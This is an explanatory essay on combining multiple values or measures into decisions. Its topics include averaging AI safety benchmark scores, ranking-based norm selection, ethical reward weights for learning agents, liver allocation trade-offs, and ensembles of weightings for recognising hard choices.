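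A pass mark requires the fewest assumptions about the scales, since it uses only the order of scores within each test, but someone has to choose the level. Using 0.90 for every test is probably a mistake, because a model could pass while mishandling ten of the 100 most obviously harmful requests. Setting a separate mark for each test would avoid this. A pass mark also doesn't rank the models that pass, or distinguish a model just below the mark from one far below it.

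### Diversity and stability

A composite of very similar tests is easy to defend because the weights hardly matter, but it measures little more than a single test would. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) studied this trade-off in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. Their measure of diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and 1 if the rankings are effectively random.

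For the benchmarks that average scores, they measured stability by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share α of the answers stays intact, a model's expected score on the task becomes

α × old score + (1 − α) × score by chance.

An interval scale allows this change. The models keep their order on the task and the gaps between them shrink in proportion, so the change has the same effect on the overall ranking as giving the task less weight. Zhang and Hardt then searched for the mix of changes that would disturb the overall ranking most.

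More diverse benchmarks were less stable. Diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs that changed places, and 0.77 with the largest change in any one model's rank. On OpenLLM, a varied set of six tasks, diversity was 0.82 and 54% of pairs could change places. On GLUE, whose language tasks are more alike, the figures were 0.16 and 11%.

Part of this follows from arithmetic, because changing the weights can reverse the order of two models only if each does better on some tasks. The percentages are also worst cases, from a search that could weight one task at least a hundred times as heavily as another. Even when at least half of each task's answers had to stay intact, 13% of model pairs on OpenLLM could change places, and one model could move about 45 places in a list of 100.

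Ranking the models on each task and combining the ranks avoids the need for a common unit, but the order of two models can then depend on which others are included. Zhang and Hardt found that more diverse benchmarks of this kind were also less stable, with weaker correlations of 0.61 and 0.50. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) give an example in which models are ranked on accuracy, speed and brevity on history questions. Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than every other model. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank by one place and moved GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude overall. They found similar reversals in 44 of 57 subjects.

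Adding a model can change how the existing models compare under a stretched average, but not under a plain average, because their original scores stay the same. If Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse than GPT-4o on both FORTRESS measures, is added to the three models above, GPT-4o's stretched average rises to 0.55 and breaks its tie with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Majority voting, in which one model beats another if it does better on more measures, can produce cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They also proved that cycles disappear under certain conditions. One is that the models can be ordered in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. This condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested. Even without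 cycles, every measure has one vote, so the choice of measures determines how much weight each kind of behaviour gets. In HELM Safety, tests of harmful requests would have three of the five votes.

### The case for a composite

The ranking by HELM Safety's average is fairly robust for the six models in the October 2025 results. The plain mean, the stretched mean, the geometric mean and majority voting all give the same order, and ranking by minimum score swaps only Gemini and Llama, which are 0.01 apart on HarmBench. The average is therefore good enough for a quick idea of which models did better on these tests, whatever the exact gaps between scores mean.

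A fixed formula also makes it harder for developers to report only the tests on which their models do well, and it lets people follow scores over time. Scores can be compared over time only while the tests stay the same and still separate the models. HarmBench had 321 prompts in the 2024 edition, while Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* lists 400 for the later edition and marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes the best models well. An average can also rise or hold steady while the score on one test gets worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.981 on HarmBench in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92 a year later, though changes to the test may explain some of the drop.

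Publishing each benchmark's score beside the average takes almost no extra work and deals with much of the problem of compensation. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, a 2026 evaluation of models, gives GPT-5.2 the highest average safe rate, 91.59%, but also reports that Qwen3-VL scored only 45% on BBQ. Kaiyom and colleagues also used separate scores to find that GPT-4 Turbo did poorly on BBQ. They warn that even the models with the best averages are very likely to behave unsafely in some situations, since the five tests cover only some of the risks.

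## Choosing norms from a ranking of values

A hospital may be sure that privacy matters more than security without being able to say how many points of security a point of privacy is worth. Marc Serramia and his colleagues have tried to choose norms using only judgements of this kind. Their programs take a ranking of values and a list of candidate norms, and search for the best set of norms to put in force.

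The lists of candidate norms can be long. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Parlement et Citoyens, a website where French citizens take part in lawmaking. Eleven consultations there had produced 1,411 proposals. Some proposals conflict and others overlap, so a legislature can't adopt them all. A set of norms is "sound" if it has neither conflicts nor redundancy.

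### Utilities from an order

In the 2018 method, a policy-maker ranks the values and rates how far each norm promotes or demotes each value, from −1 to 1. The program then turns the ranking into numbers:

utility of a value = a random number between 0 and 1 + the utilities of the values immediately below it.

The program calculates a norm's utility by multiplying each of its ratings by the utility of the corresponding value and adding the results. A set's utility is the sum of its norms' utilities. Standard optimization software finds the sound set with the highest utility, which took three to four minutes in tests with 5,000 norms.

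The random numbers are meant to prevent ties, but they can also decide the outcome. If the policy-maker leaves two values unranked, chance can determine which gets the higher utility. Chance can matter even when the ranking is complete. Suppose the hospital ranks privacy above security and security above speed, and is considering two norms for its AI assistant, deleting all conversations every night or keeping them. Deleting them promotes privacy. Keeping them promotes security, because investigators can trace a break-in, and also speed, because staff don't have to repeat themselves.

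If p, s and t are the random numbers for privacy, security and speed, the three utilities are p + s + t, s + t, and t. If each norm fully promotes its values and demotes none, deletion scores p + s + t and keeping scores s + 2t. Deletion therefore wins only if p is larger than t, which is as likely as not.

The same problem arises without any randomness, because many sets of weights fit one ranking:

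| Norm | Promotes | Total with weights 4, 2, 1 | Total with weights 3, 2, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete conversations | privacy | 4 | 3 |
| Keep conversations | security and speed | 3 | 3.5 |

Both sets of weights put privacy first, security second and speed third, yet they lead to different choices of norm. The ranking still settles most other comparisons. Three values can form eight combinations, counting the empty one, which makes 28 pairs to compare. For 27 of them, all positive weights that fit the ranking give the same answer. The exception is privacy alone against security and speed together. With four values, the ranking leaves ten of 120 pairs unsettled.

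### The qualitative rule

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, dropped both the ratings and the utilities. The policy-maker now states only whether a norm promotes a value, and has to rank all the values, though some may tie. The method has four steps:

1. Rank groups of norms. The norms that promote the top value form the first group, those that promote the second value form the next, and so on.
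2. Rank single norms. Each norm gets a list that counts how many values it promotes at each rank. To compare two norms, read their lists from the left, like words in a dictionary, and stop at the first difference.
3. Rank sets of norms. Norms with identical lists form a class. Each set gets a list that counts its members in each class, starting with the best class, and these lists are also in dictionary order.
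4. Take the highest-ranking sound set.

In the hospital example, deletion has the list (1, 0, 0) and keeping has (0, 1, 1). Deletion wins because its first entry is higher, and it would still win if keeping promoted twenty lower-ranked values.

The paper's example is an airport border with seven candidate norms. One lets everybody cross freely, which promotes free movement. The other six promote safety by requiring an identity card, a passport, a security check, or a customs form from everybody, from foreigners only or from locals only. If free movement ranks above safety, the rule chooses free crossing and no checks. With utilities of 2 for free movement and 1 for safety, the passport, the security check and the form for everybody would together beat free crossing by 3 to 2. Serramia and colleagues object that this goes against the policy-maker's preferences.

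Someone can prefer free movement to safety and still prefer three safety measures to one measure for free movement. The example also misrepresents the 2018 method a little, because that method records demotion as well as promotion. In its version of the airport example, each safety norm fully demotes free movement, so with utilities of 2 for free movement and 1 for safety, each norm scores 1 − 2 = −1, and adding more of them only lowers the total. Safety norms can outscore free crossing only if they do little harm to free movement. If each demoted it by just 0.1, each would score 0.8, and two would score 1.6, more than free crossing at 2 − 1 = 1. In that case the checks may well be the better choice.

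Unlike the alignment degree, the qualitative method ranks sets of norms without measuring how aligned each one is. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) says that this definition of value alignment "seems far removed from the others in the literature".

### Weights for the solver

Seven norms form 128 sets, and each additional norm doubles the number, so a program can't list every set when there are hundreds of candidates. Serramia and colleagues therefore bring numbers back for the optimization software:

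weight of a norm = 1 + the total weight of all norms in lower classes.

At the airport, each of the six safety norms weighs 1, and free crossing weighs 1 + 6 = 7. The software maximizes

7x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ + x₇,

where each x is 1 if the norm is in force and 0 if not, and further constraints exclude unsound sets. Because a norm always outweighs everything in the classes below it, the totals put the sets in exactly the same order as the lists, which the paper proves.

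The 7 does not measure how important free movement is. It would become 10 if the policy-maker added three more safety norms to the candidates, even if nobody's values changed.

These weights also undermine one of the group's arguments. In an undated manuscript, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Value-aligned AI*, warn that many "mediocre norms" can outscore one norm that promotes the top value, and they blame the additivity of utilities. But the totals above are additive too, and no combination of safety norms can reach 7. The problem was the size of the weights. (Their other complaint, that policy-makers find it hard to supply degrees of promotion, is more convincing.)

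With ten norms in every class, weights of this kind increase elevenfold from one class to the next. With seventeen classes, a norm in the top class would weigh about 46 quadrillion, but ordinary computer arithmetic can't represent every whole number exactly beyond about 9 quadrillion. A program can avoid the problem by maximizing the number of norms from the top class first, holding that number fixed, and then doing the same for each lower class in turn.

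### What the rule counts

The qualitative rule avoids measuring how much a norm promotes a value, but it counts norms, so it treats all the norms in a class as equal. Suppose safety ranks above free movement at the airport. Serramia and colleagues report two best sets, each with a security check, a form for everybody, and either an identity card or a passport. Their own definitions give six best sets, because a form for foreigners only, or for locals only, counts as much as a form for everybody.

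If the two values tie, all seven norms fall into one class, and the rule picks the sound set with the most norms. Safety then wins by three norms to one. The paper criticizes the 2018 method for this same bias toward values with many norms. An official could increase the bias by splitting the security check into a bag check and a body scan.

A more serious flaw is that counting norms can favour the weaker option. A sound set cannot combine a general norm with any of its narrower versions, and it cannot contain all the narrower versions either, because the general norm would cover the same cases. Suppose safety ranks first and the narrower customs forms are for locals, for other Europeans and for everybody else. The rule would choose two of these three forms over a single form for all travellers, because two norms count for more than one. One group of travellers would then fill in no form.

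### Strict priority as an exchange rate

Serramia, López-Sánchez and colleagues (2021), in *On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment*, extended the method to other choices, such as which students to admit. They also proved that the third step is the only way to get from a ranking of single items to a ranking of sets that meets four conditions:

- sets with one member follow the ranking of the items;
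- the items' names make no difference;
- if one set is at least as good as another, adding items to it makes it strictly better;
- if one set beats another, adding items to the losing set cannot reverse the result when they all rank below everything in the winning set.

The last condition already contains the priority rule, because if free crossing ranks above a passport check, it must also rank above the passport check plus any number of other safety norms. People who would give up free crossing for enough safety will reject this condition, and the proof gives them no reason to accept it. Serramia and colleagues say the method suits decisions that reward excellence, such as awarding prizes, and that whether it applies depends strongly on the context. Ignoring safety at an airport may do harm that ignoring the weaker candidates for a prize does not.

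Strict priority avoids the need for a common unit. A rule that considers security only to break ties on privacy will give the same result if someone relabels the privacy ratings and the security ratings separately, as long as each set keeps its order. The same relabeling could change the result of the hospital's average.

Strict priority still involves a judgment about how much of one value to give up for another. If privacy has strict priority over security, no gain in security, however large, makes up for any loss of privacy, however small. A system rated 9.01 on privacy and 0 on security would rank above one rated 9 on privacy and 10 on security. This amounts to an exchange rate with no upper limit, which few people would accept for most pairs of values. If saving lives had strict priority, Chang's emergency room doctor could never stop for a good meal while working longer would save someone.

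The results become more extreme as the top value is recorded more finely. If the hospital records only whether a system protects privacy, many systems will tie and the choice will often depend on security. If it rates privacy to three decimal places, ties will be rare and security will hardly ever affect the choice. A hospital that rounds its privacy ratings to give security more influence is choosing how much privacy to sacrifice, which is the judgement it hoped to avoid.

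### The return to degrees

The group kept both approaches. Serramia Amoros's doctoral thesis, *Value-aligned norm selection* (2021), offers policy-makers quantitative and qualitative methods. In 2023, *Building rankings encompassing multiple criteria to support qualitative decision-making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues) continued the qualitative work, while *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues) returned to numerical degrees of promotion. The latter paper gives two reasons for using degrees but does not argue against the qualitative rule.

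One reason is that earlier work used degrees of promotion without explaining where they come from. Drawing on moral philosophy, Serramia and colleagues derive them from how praiseworthy an action is. For a norm that makes an action obligatory, the formula is

promotion = (praise for doing it − praise for not doing it) ÷ 2.

The paper scores a norm by multiplying how much it promotes each value by that value's "relevance" and adding up the results. The relevances have to follow the ranking of the values, but the paper says there is "no universal relevance function". Its example formula gives each value a relevance of 1 plus the relevances of all the values below it. For three values, this gives relevances of 4, 2 and 1, under which the hospital should delete its conversations. Relevances of 3, 2 and 1.5 also satisfy the paper's conditions, but under these the hospital should keep the conversations.

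The paper's main illustration comes from Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*. In their public civility game, agents on their way somewhere find garbage in their path. Civility ranks above timeliness, with relevances of 2 and 1, and only one of the three norms can be in force:

| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
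| Agents may kick garbage out of the way | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Agents must clean up garbage in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agents must clean up all the garbage they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |

The second norm scores highest, but the ranking alone does not ensure this. If civility counted more than five times as much as timeliness, the best norm would require agents to clean up everything they saw. If it counted less than 1.25 times as much, every norm would score below zero, and the best choice would be to have no norm. Giving civility strict priority would also require agents to clean up everything, because a gain of 0.1 on civility would justify any loss in timeliness.

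The second reason for using degrees is that societies may rank values the same way but interpret them differently. The paper takes an example from the European survey answers that Lera-Leri and colleagues also used. Sweden and Czechia both rank permissiveness above religiosity, but religious Swedes rate same-sex parents at 0.44 and religious Czechs rate them at −0.09. The program recommends permitting divorce and adoption by same-sex couples in both countries, and prohibiting both in Albania.

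Plus and minus signs alone would have given the same recommendations. In Sweden both values favour both actions, and in Albania both values oppose them. The only conflict is over adoption in Czechia, where the higher-ranking value favours it. The example supports recording demotion, which the 2020 paper left for future work, but not measuring its degree. The three customs forms at the airport are a better reason to measure degrees, because checking everybody presumably does more for safety than checking only locals.

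Serramia and colleagues say their approach is limited partly because it is "inherently utilitarian" and because it may be impossible to quantify how good a norm is for a value.

### A weight for a learning agent

No single score can reproduce strict priority on continuous scales. Each level of privacy would need its own separate stretch of the number line for the scores of different levels of security. Each stretch would contain a different fraction, but a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions. The airport's weights work because norms come in whole units.

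A program that learns by trial and error can also use a single score, because it needs to find only the best policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar gave a method for this in 2021, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*. The agent has an objective of its own, such as reaching its destination quickly, and an ethical objective, with rewards for praiseworthy actions and penalties for breaking norms. The designer wants the policy with the highest ethical total and, if several policies share it, the one that does best on the agent's own objective. Standard learning software maximizes one reward, so the designer gives the agent

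reward = own reward + w × ethical reward

and needs a large enough w, the ethical weight. The numbers below are invented to show how this works:

| Policy | Own total | Ethical total | Sum with w = 2 | Sum with w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick the garbage aside | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Walk around it | 8 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| Take it straight to a bin | 5 | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| Take it to a bin by a detour | 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |

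The designer wants the agent to go straight to the bin. This policy beats a less ethical one when the weight w is greater than the other policy's lead on the agent's own objective divided by its ethical shortfall. That ratio is 5 ÷ 3 for kicking and 3 ÷ 1 for walking around, so any weight above 3 is enough.

The method can find this threshold without checking every policy. It first computes the policies that are best for at least one weight, which here are the first three. It then takes the two with the highest ethical totals and divides the difference in their own totals by the difference in their ethical totals: (8 − 5) ÷ (3 − 2) = 3. A finite threshold exists because an environment with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many fixed policies, so the gap between the best ethical total and the next best can't be arbitrarily small. Unlike the balanced firefighting sequence,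 the policy that strict priority favours can always be reached by a weighted sum, because it lies at one end of the Pareto front.

A single number can therefore make the agent choose as strict priority requires, but it may not reproduce the whole ranking. With a weight of 4, walking around the garbage scores higher than the more ethical policy of taking it to a bin by a detour. Ranking all four policies correctly would require a weight above 5. The misranking makes no difference if the agent learns the best policy, but an agent that stops learning early might settle for walking around the garbage.

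The threshold also holds only for the environment in which the designer calculated it. If kicking the garbage aside were worth 20 to the agent instead of 10, an agent with a weight of 4 would kick it, and the designer would have to raise the weight above 5.

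## Liver allocation and decisions without a single score

The designer of the garbage-collecting agent knew which value came first and needed only a weight large enough to enforce it, but American liver allocation has no agreed priority. Sharing livers over long distances gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but the organs spend longer in transit, which costs money and can damage them.

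Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues simulated many possible allocation policies in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, without giving any of them an overall score. Wang (2025) reports that they simulated hundreds, and uses the study as a main example in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, which asks whether AI agents can recognise unranked options.

### Many policies and no total

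The simulations used American records of waiting lists and donated organs from 2010 and 2011. Bertsimas and colleagues ran each policy 20 times and averaged the results. They considered seven schemes, which differ in how much a candidate's distance from the donor hospital matters.

| Scheme | How location counts | What designers can adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized districts | candidates in the donor's district have priority | number and borders of the districts |
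| Acuity circles | three circles around the donor hospital, with narrow bands of urgency | radii, and the line between low and medium urgency |
| Broader 2-circle | similar, with wider bands for urgent candidates | radii, and the line between medium and high urgency |
| Concentric circles | two circles, no bands | radii |
| Population circles | two circles, each drawn to contain a set number of candidates | the two numbers |
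| Continuous scoring | a penalty for every mile | size of the penalty |
| Binned continuous scoring | the same, with distance rounded to the nearest 50 nautical miles | size of the penalty |

In continuous scoring, the most urgent cases within 600 nautical miles come first. Everybody else in the country then gets

score = urgency − λ × distance,

and the candidate with the highest score gets the next offer. Urgency is usually the MELD score, a number from 6 to 40 that predicts the risk of death without a transplant. Suppose one candidate has a MELD of 32 and is 400 miles away, and another has a MELD of 26 and is 50 miles away. If λ is 0.01, they score 28 and 25.5, so the sicker candidate gets the offer. If λ is 0.02, they score 24 and 25, and the nearer one does.

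Each of these policies is therefore a single-number rule with an exact exchange rate between urgency and miles. (The rate treats every MELD point alike, although the risk of death doesn't rise by the same amount with each point.) But λ doesn't measure how many deaths a given improvement in regional equity would justify. It is a setting, and only the simulation can show its effect on deaths and inequality.

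For every policy, the researchers recorded deaths, transplants, transport distance and time, and the share of livers that travelled by air. They measured regional inequality as the variance between areas in the median MELD score at transplant. If patients typically get a liver at a score of 35 in one area and 25 in another, those in the first area have to become much sicker before they get a transplant.

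They then plotted the policies on a Pareto front, which leaves out any policy that another beats on one outcome without doing worse on the rest. This comparison uses only the order of the results within each outcome, so replacing the variance with its square root, the standard deviation, would leave the same policies on the front, though it might change how a weighted sum ranks them.

However, a Pareto front rules out fewer options as the number of outcomes grows. If the outcomes were unrelated, the chance that one of two policies beat the other on all of them would be 1/2 with two outcomes, 1/8 with four, and about 1/500 with ten. The liver study also broke down deaths and transplants by age, gender, race and donation area. Almost any policy will be best for some group in some area, so the front isn't much use until someone decides which outcomes count. That decision can affect which policy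 is chosen as much as weighting the outcomes would.

Some improvements can be identified without weighting the outcomes. *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* compares acuity circles, which the United States had already adopted, with a new composite score. Over three simulated years, the new score reduced deaths from 7,771 to 7,679 and the average distance from 273 to 264 nautical miles. Because both outcomes improved, preferring the new score on those two doesn't require deciding how many miles a life is worth. The other outcomes stayed near current values, but some may have been slightly worse.

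Bertsimas and colleagues left the choice among the policies on the front to the people who make transplant policy. Papalexopoulos (2022), in *Multi-Objective Optimization for Public Policy*, explains that those people often disagree about how to balance efficiency and fairness, and may have no technical training. Trade-off curves show them which outcomes are achievable. In related work, Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues (2022) describe the aim as helping everyone involved form value judgements based on evidence.

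Policymakers eventually have to choose how to balance the outcomes. According to *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, the same approach helped design the policy under which the United States has allocated all lungs from deceased donors since March 2023. The researchers could leave the balance open, but the policy had to set one in order to rank patients for each lung.

### What the front leaves out

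Wang thinks AI agents are poorly suited to making that last choice, because designers build them to optimise. Many optimisers use a weighted sum. A self-driving car's planner, for example, combines safety, comfort, progress, position in the lane and energy use into one penalty score for each path and takes the path with the lowest score. Engineers tune the weights until the car drives reliably in tests, and nobody claims the weights are a defensible judgement about risk. Because every path gets a score, the planner can't represent two paths as unranked.

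Keeping a Pareto front doesn't solve this. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Both options are on the front because only one includes cake, but the choice is easy. The front also doesn't distinguish options that can't be ranked from options that are equally good. A shopper might be indifferent between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges, or unable to rank them, and either way both bundles stay on the front.

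Wang calls this the Identification Problem. A program's uncertainty doesn't solve it, because an even split between two actions could also come from too little information or from the actions being equally good.

Wang separately argues that large language models can describe a choice as hard but only play the role of someone making it, since they don't want the holiday or the money at stake. This is the least satisfying part of the paper, because many agents now use language models to book trips and spend money. Whatever goes on inside such an agent, its users have an interest in whether it can recognise choices they would want to make themselves.

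According to Wang, three alignment problems follow from the failure to identify unranked options.

| Problem | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Blockage | people's values may support many sets of weights, but the agent needs one |
| Untrustworthiness | people are wary of a decision-maker who never finds any choice hard |
| Unreliability | choices that people made without a preference look like preferences in the data |

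Wang argues that blockage would remain even if all experts in ethics agreed with complete certainty, because they might agree that several sets of weights are acceptable and none is uniquely correct. This is right if there are such cases, though Wang sets aside without argument the view that there is always a hidden ranking. But the damage is smaller than "blockage" suggests. An agent that used any one of the acceptable sets would never choose an option the experts considered a mistake. It would, however, wrongly report one option as better when the experts think neither is, so nobody would know there was a decision left to make.

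The case for untrustworthiness rests on the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. If he had found the choice easy, we would think something was wrong with him. That may be true of a person, but Wang concedes that people have long relied on ordinary software that never identifies a choice as hard. People could also come to trust a program that labels choices as hard at random.

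Choices are unreliable evidence of preferences, partly for the same reason that forced choices are. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred it, picked arbitrarily, or formed the preference while deciding. Wang doubts that surveys can help, because few people could tell "incommensurable" from "equally good" on a form. But respondents don't need to understand the distinction, because a researcher can use the small-improvement test and ask again with Lisbon slightly cheaper. The test still can't rule out that respondents don't know which option is better.

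### Chang's and Goodman's earlier warnings

Others had already called for AI that recognises hard choices. Bryce Goodman argued in 2021 that such choices set a "hard limit" on AI that makes decisions. Ruth Chang took this up in 2024, and Wang reports her view that if machines are to share our values and choose for us, they should face hard choices too, and should stop and wait for human input when they do.

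Wang agrees that Chang and Goodman raised an important question but objects to their answers. Chang does not say which kind of AI she means, and Goodman, who wrote before ChatGPT, discusses only supervised learning and reinforcement learning. Neither explains why a machine must recognise hard choices when earlier software didn't have to. Wang also complains that Chang defines hard choices by the reasons people have for acting, even though no existing machine responds to reasons.

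This last complaint doesn't weaken Chang's position much. A program could usefully flag choices that are hard for people, just as a smoke alarm usefully detects danger without having any reason to fear it. Wang's own solution also depends on which weightings are "permissible", and presumably human reasons determine which ones are.

The stronger objection is that a car can't hand over to its driver every time it can't rank two paths, and stopping to wait may be the most dangerous option. Liver allocation suggests a compromise in which people settle the policy in advance and a program applies it to each organ. This works when designers can foresee the kinds of conflict that will arise, but it works less well for an agent with general tasks.

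### Ranking by a set of weightings

Wang's proposed solution is an ensemble, a group of reward models that each use slightly different weights. The agent prefers an option if every model scores it highest, and treats the choice as hard if the top-scoring option differs between models. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person's permissible rankings to the members of a jury.

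Suppose three liver policies have the following invented scores, from 0 to 1, for saving lives and for regional equity. P+ is a slightly improved version of P. The policymakers agree that the weight on lives should be between 0.4 and 0.7, with the rest on equity.

| Policy | Lives | Equity | Total with weight 0.4 on lives | Total with weight 0.7 on lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.650 |
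| P+ | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.508 | 0.664 |
| Q | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.620 | 0.560 |
| S | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.280 | 0.415 |

Q beats P at one end of the range of weights and loses at the other, so the two are unranked. P+ beats P under every weighting but is still unranked with Q, as in Raz's example of the two careers. No improvement in lives alone could make P better than Q, because at a weight of 0.4 P would need a lives score of 1.1. Raising P's equity score above 0.5 would make it better than Q.

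Q also beats S under every weighting in the range. A Pareto comparison of the two would keep both, because S is slightly better on lives. The set of weightings can therefore rule out S, much as a person would reject the cake, and still leave P and Q unranked. This method falls between a Pareto comparison and an ordinary weighted sum. With every weight from 0 to 1 in the set, it would rank one policy above another only when a Pareto comparison did, and with a single weight it would be a weighted sum.

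The mathematics behind the proposal dates back to 1962, when Robert Aumann developed a theory of expected utility without completeness, the assumption that an agent ranks every pair of options. He showed that a single utility function can agree with all the agent's preferences, but it also ranks pairs that the agent leaves unranked. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed how to avoid these extra rankings by using a set of functions. Under standard conditions on preferences between gambles, one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. Their theorem doesn't require the functions to be weighted sums of separate values.

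The philosopher Isaac Levi used sets of weightings for cases in which people are uncertain how to combine their values. In his procedure, as London and Mohseni (2025) describe it in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, an agent considers all the mixtures of its values, keeps the options that do well enough by them, and applies further values if several remain. In its simplest form, the procedure keeps every option that is best under at least one weighting. This rule is stricter than comparing options in pairs. For example, if the weights run from 0.3 to 0.7, the balanced firefighting sequence cannot be ranked against either the cautious or the daring one, but the rule eliminates it because no weighting makes it the best of the three.

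Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimisation, a method for making decisions when some numbers are uncertain. One proposed difference is that robust optimisation uses a continuous range of weights while the ensemble uses separate, exact ones. This makes no difference with two values and weighted sums. P's lead over Q is 0.7 × weight − 0.4, which changes steadily with the weight, so a policy that wins at both ends of the range wins everywhere in between. How each method uses the weights matters more. Robust optimisation usually picks the option with the best worst case, which here is Q, whose total never falls below 0.56, while the ensemble leaves P and Q unranked.

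Wang also distinguishes robust optimisation, which assumes there is a correct weight that nobody knows, from the ensemble, which assumes there is none. But the program would be the same on either assumption. Policymakers who believed that a single correct weight lay somewhere from 0.4 to 0.7 would build the same ensemble and get the same disagreement between P and Q. Wang rejects an even split of probabilities because it can't distinguish unranked options from uncertainty. The ensemble fails by that standard too, because it can only reproduce a distinction that its designers have already drawn.

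The ensemble also labels too many choices as hard. With two values, options that tie at one weight can't tie at another unless their scores are identical, so the ensemble never treats two different options as equally good. It would label the choice between (0.500, 0.500) and (0.501, 0.499) as hard, though the totals differ by at most 0.0004. Adding the size of the disagreement would help. Between P and Q, each option can trail the other by about a tenth of the scale, depending on the weights, which is worth a committee's time. A car could settle tiny disagreements by itself.

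### Who sets the limits

One objection is that the range from 0.4 to 0.7 is itself a judgement. If the policymakers had chosen 0.6 to 0.7, P would have beaten Q, and a range from 0.4 to 0.5 would have put Q ahead. Someone who wants a particular policy can try to get it by arguing about the limits of the range instead of the weight.

The best reply is that some conclusions depend on the limits much less than others. S beats Q only if the weight on lives is above 0.92, so people who disagree widely about the right weight can still agree to reject S. The choice between P and Q changes at a weight of about 0.57, which is inside the proposed range. Publishing these two thresholds would let readers apply their own limits, and would take no more space than publishing a score.

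The limits also need units, as a single weight does. If the weight on lives can range from 0.4 to 0.7, a point of lives is worth between about two thirds of a point and two and a third points of equity. A set of weightings therefore still needs a rough exchange rate between lives and equity, though not an exact one.

Exact limits on the permissible weights are also hard to believe, since it would be strange if 0.40 were permissible and 0.39 were not. John Broome's worry about the blurred edges of Raz's zone applies here too. Designers still have to draw a sharp line to get a working program, but they can test whether moving it slightly changes any important decision.

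### When the choice can't wait

Policymakers can report that P and Q are unranked, but the next liver still has to go to somebody. If they do nothing, the old policy stays in force, even when everyone thinks both P and Q are better. An incomplete ranking can therefore keep the status quo in place without anybody having argued for it.

Wang says an agent that has identified a hard choice can ask a person, pick arbitrarily, or resolve the choice. Resolving it means forming a preference, through deliberation, where the agent had none. People can do this, Wang says, by reconsidering their ends. If Sartre's student decided to fight after long thought, he would partly remake himself, which tossing a coin would not do. No known AI system can change its objectives in a comparable way, which Wang calls the Resolution Problem. Some programs modify their own reward models, but only under learning rules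 that people designed to serve human purposes.

It would be easy to write a program that narrowed its range of weights until P or Q won, but on Wang's account the program would lack the standing to do so on its own behalf. The Resolution Problem is then partly about authority, and it isn't clear that anyone should want to solve it. Wang warns that an agent free to revise its objectives might adopt ones that conflict with ours, or might itself become harder to interpret. People may also want to make some trade-offs themselves. But Wang also suggests that if an agent were ever accountable for its choices, it would have to resolve hard ones, because picking at random breaks the link between the agent and the result. Wang admits that most philosophers seem to doubt that such an agent could be accountable.

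If liver allocation policies P and Q are truly unranked, a committee could choose between them by lot and do no worse than if it had voted. But drawing lots again for every organ would be unacceptable, because two patients with the same illness at the same distance could get different treatment in the same week. The committee can avoid this by choosing one policy and keeping to it, without pretending it is better.

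### Trades that end in a loss

Keeping to a choice also matters for the objection from decision theory that an agent with incomplete preferences might accept a series of individually permissible trades and end up worse off than when it started. Suppose the agent has P+. Someone offers Q in exchange, and since the two are unranked, the agent may accept. Someone then offers P for Q, and it may accept that too. It now has P, which is worse than P+ under every weighting. An agent with a single fixed weight could never lose this way.

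The agent with incomplete preferences doesn't have to lose, because it has no preference for either trade. If it tossed a fair coin at each offer, it would end up with P a quarter of the time. An agent with cyclic preferences is worse off, since it wants every trade in the cycle and may even pay for each one.

The agent can also protect itself by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up. It may trade P+ for Q but must then refuse P. If it can see both offers coming, it can rule out P before the first trade, because P+ is better, and plan to finish with P+ or Q.

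Both remedies have drawbacks. The agent has to remember what it gave up, or keep to a plan it made earlier. Its choice between Q and P will also depend on how it came to have Q, although neither option has changed. The agent could have taken P if it had started with Q, so it has no general preference for Q over P, although a critic may say it has acquired one. People often behave like this. A clarinettist who turned down a well-paid legal job might refuse the same job at lower pay, while a colleague who never got the first offer might reasonably take it.

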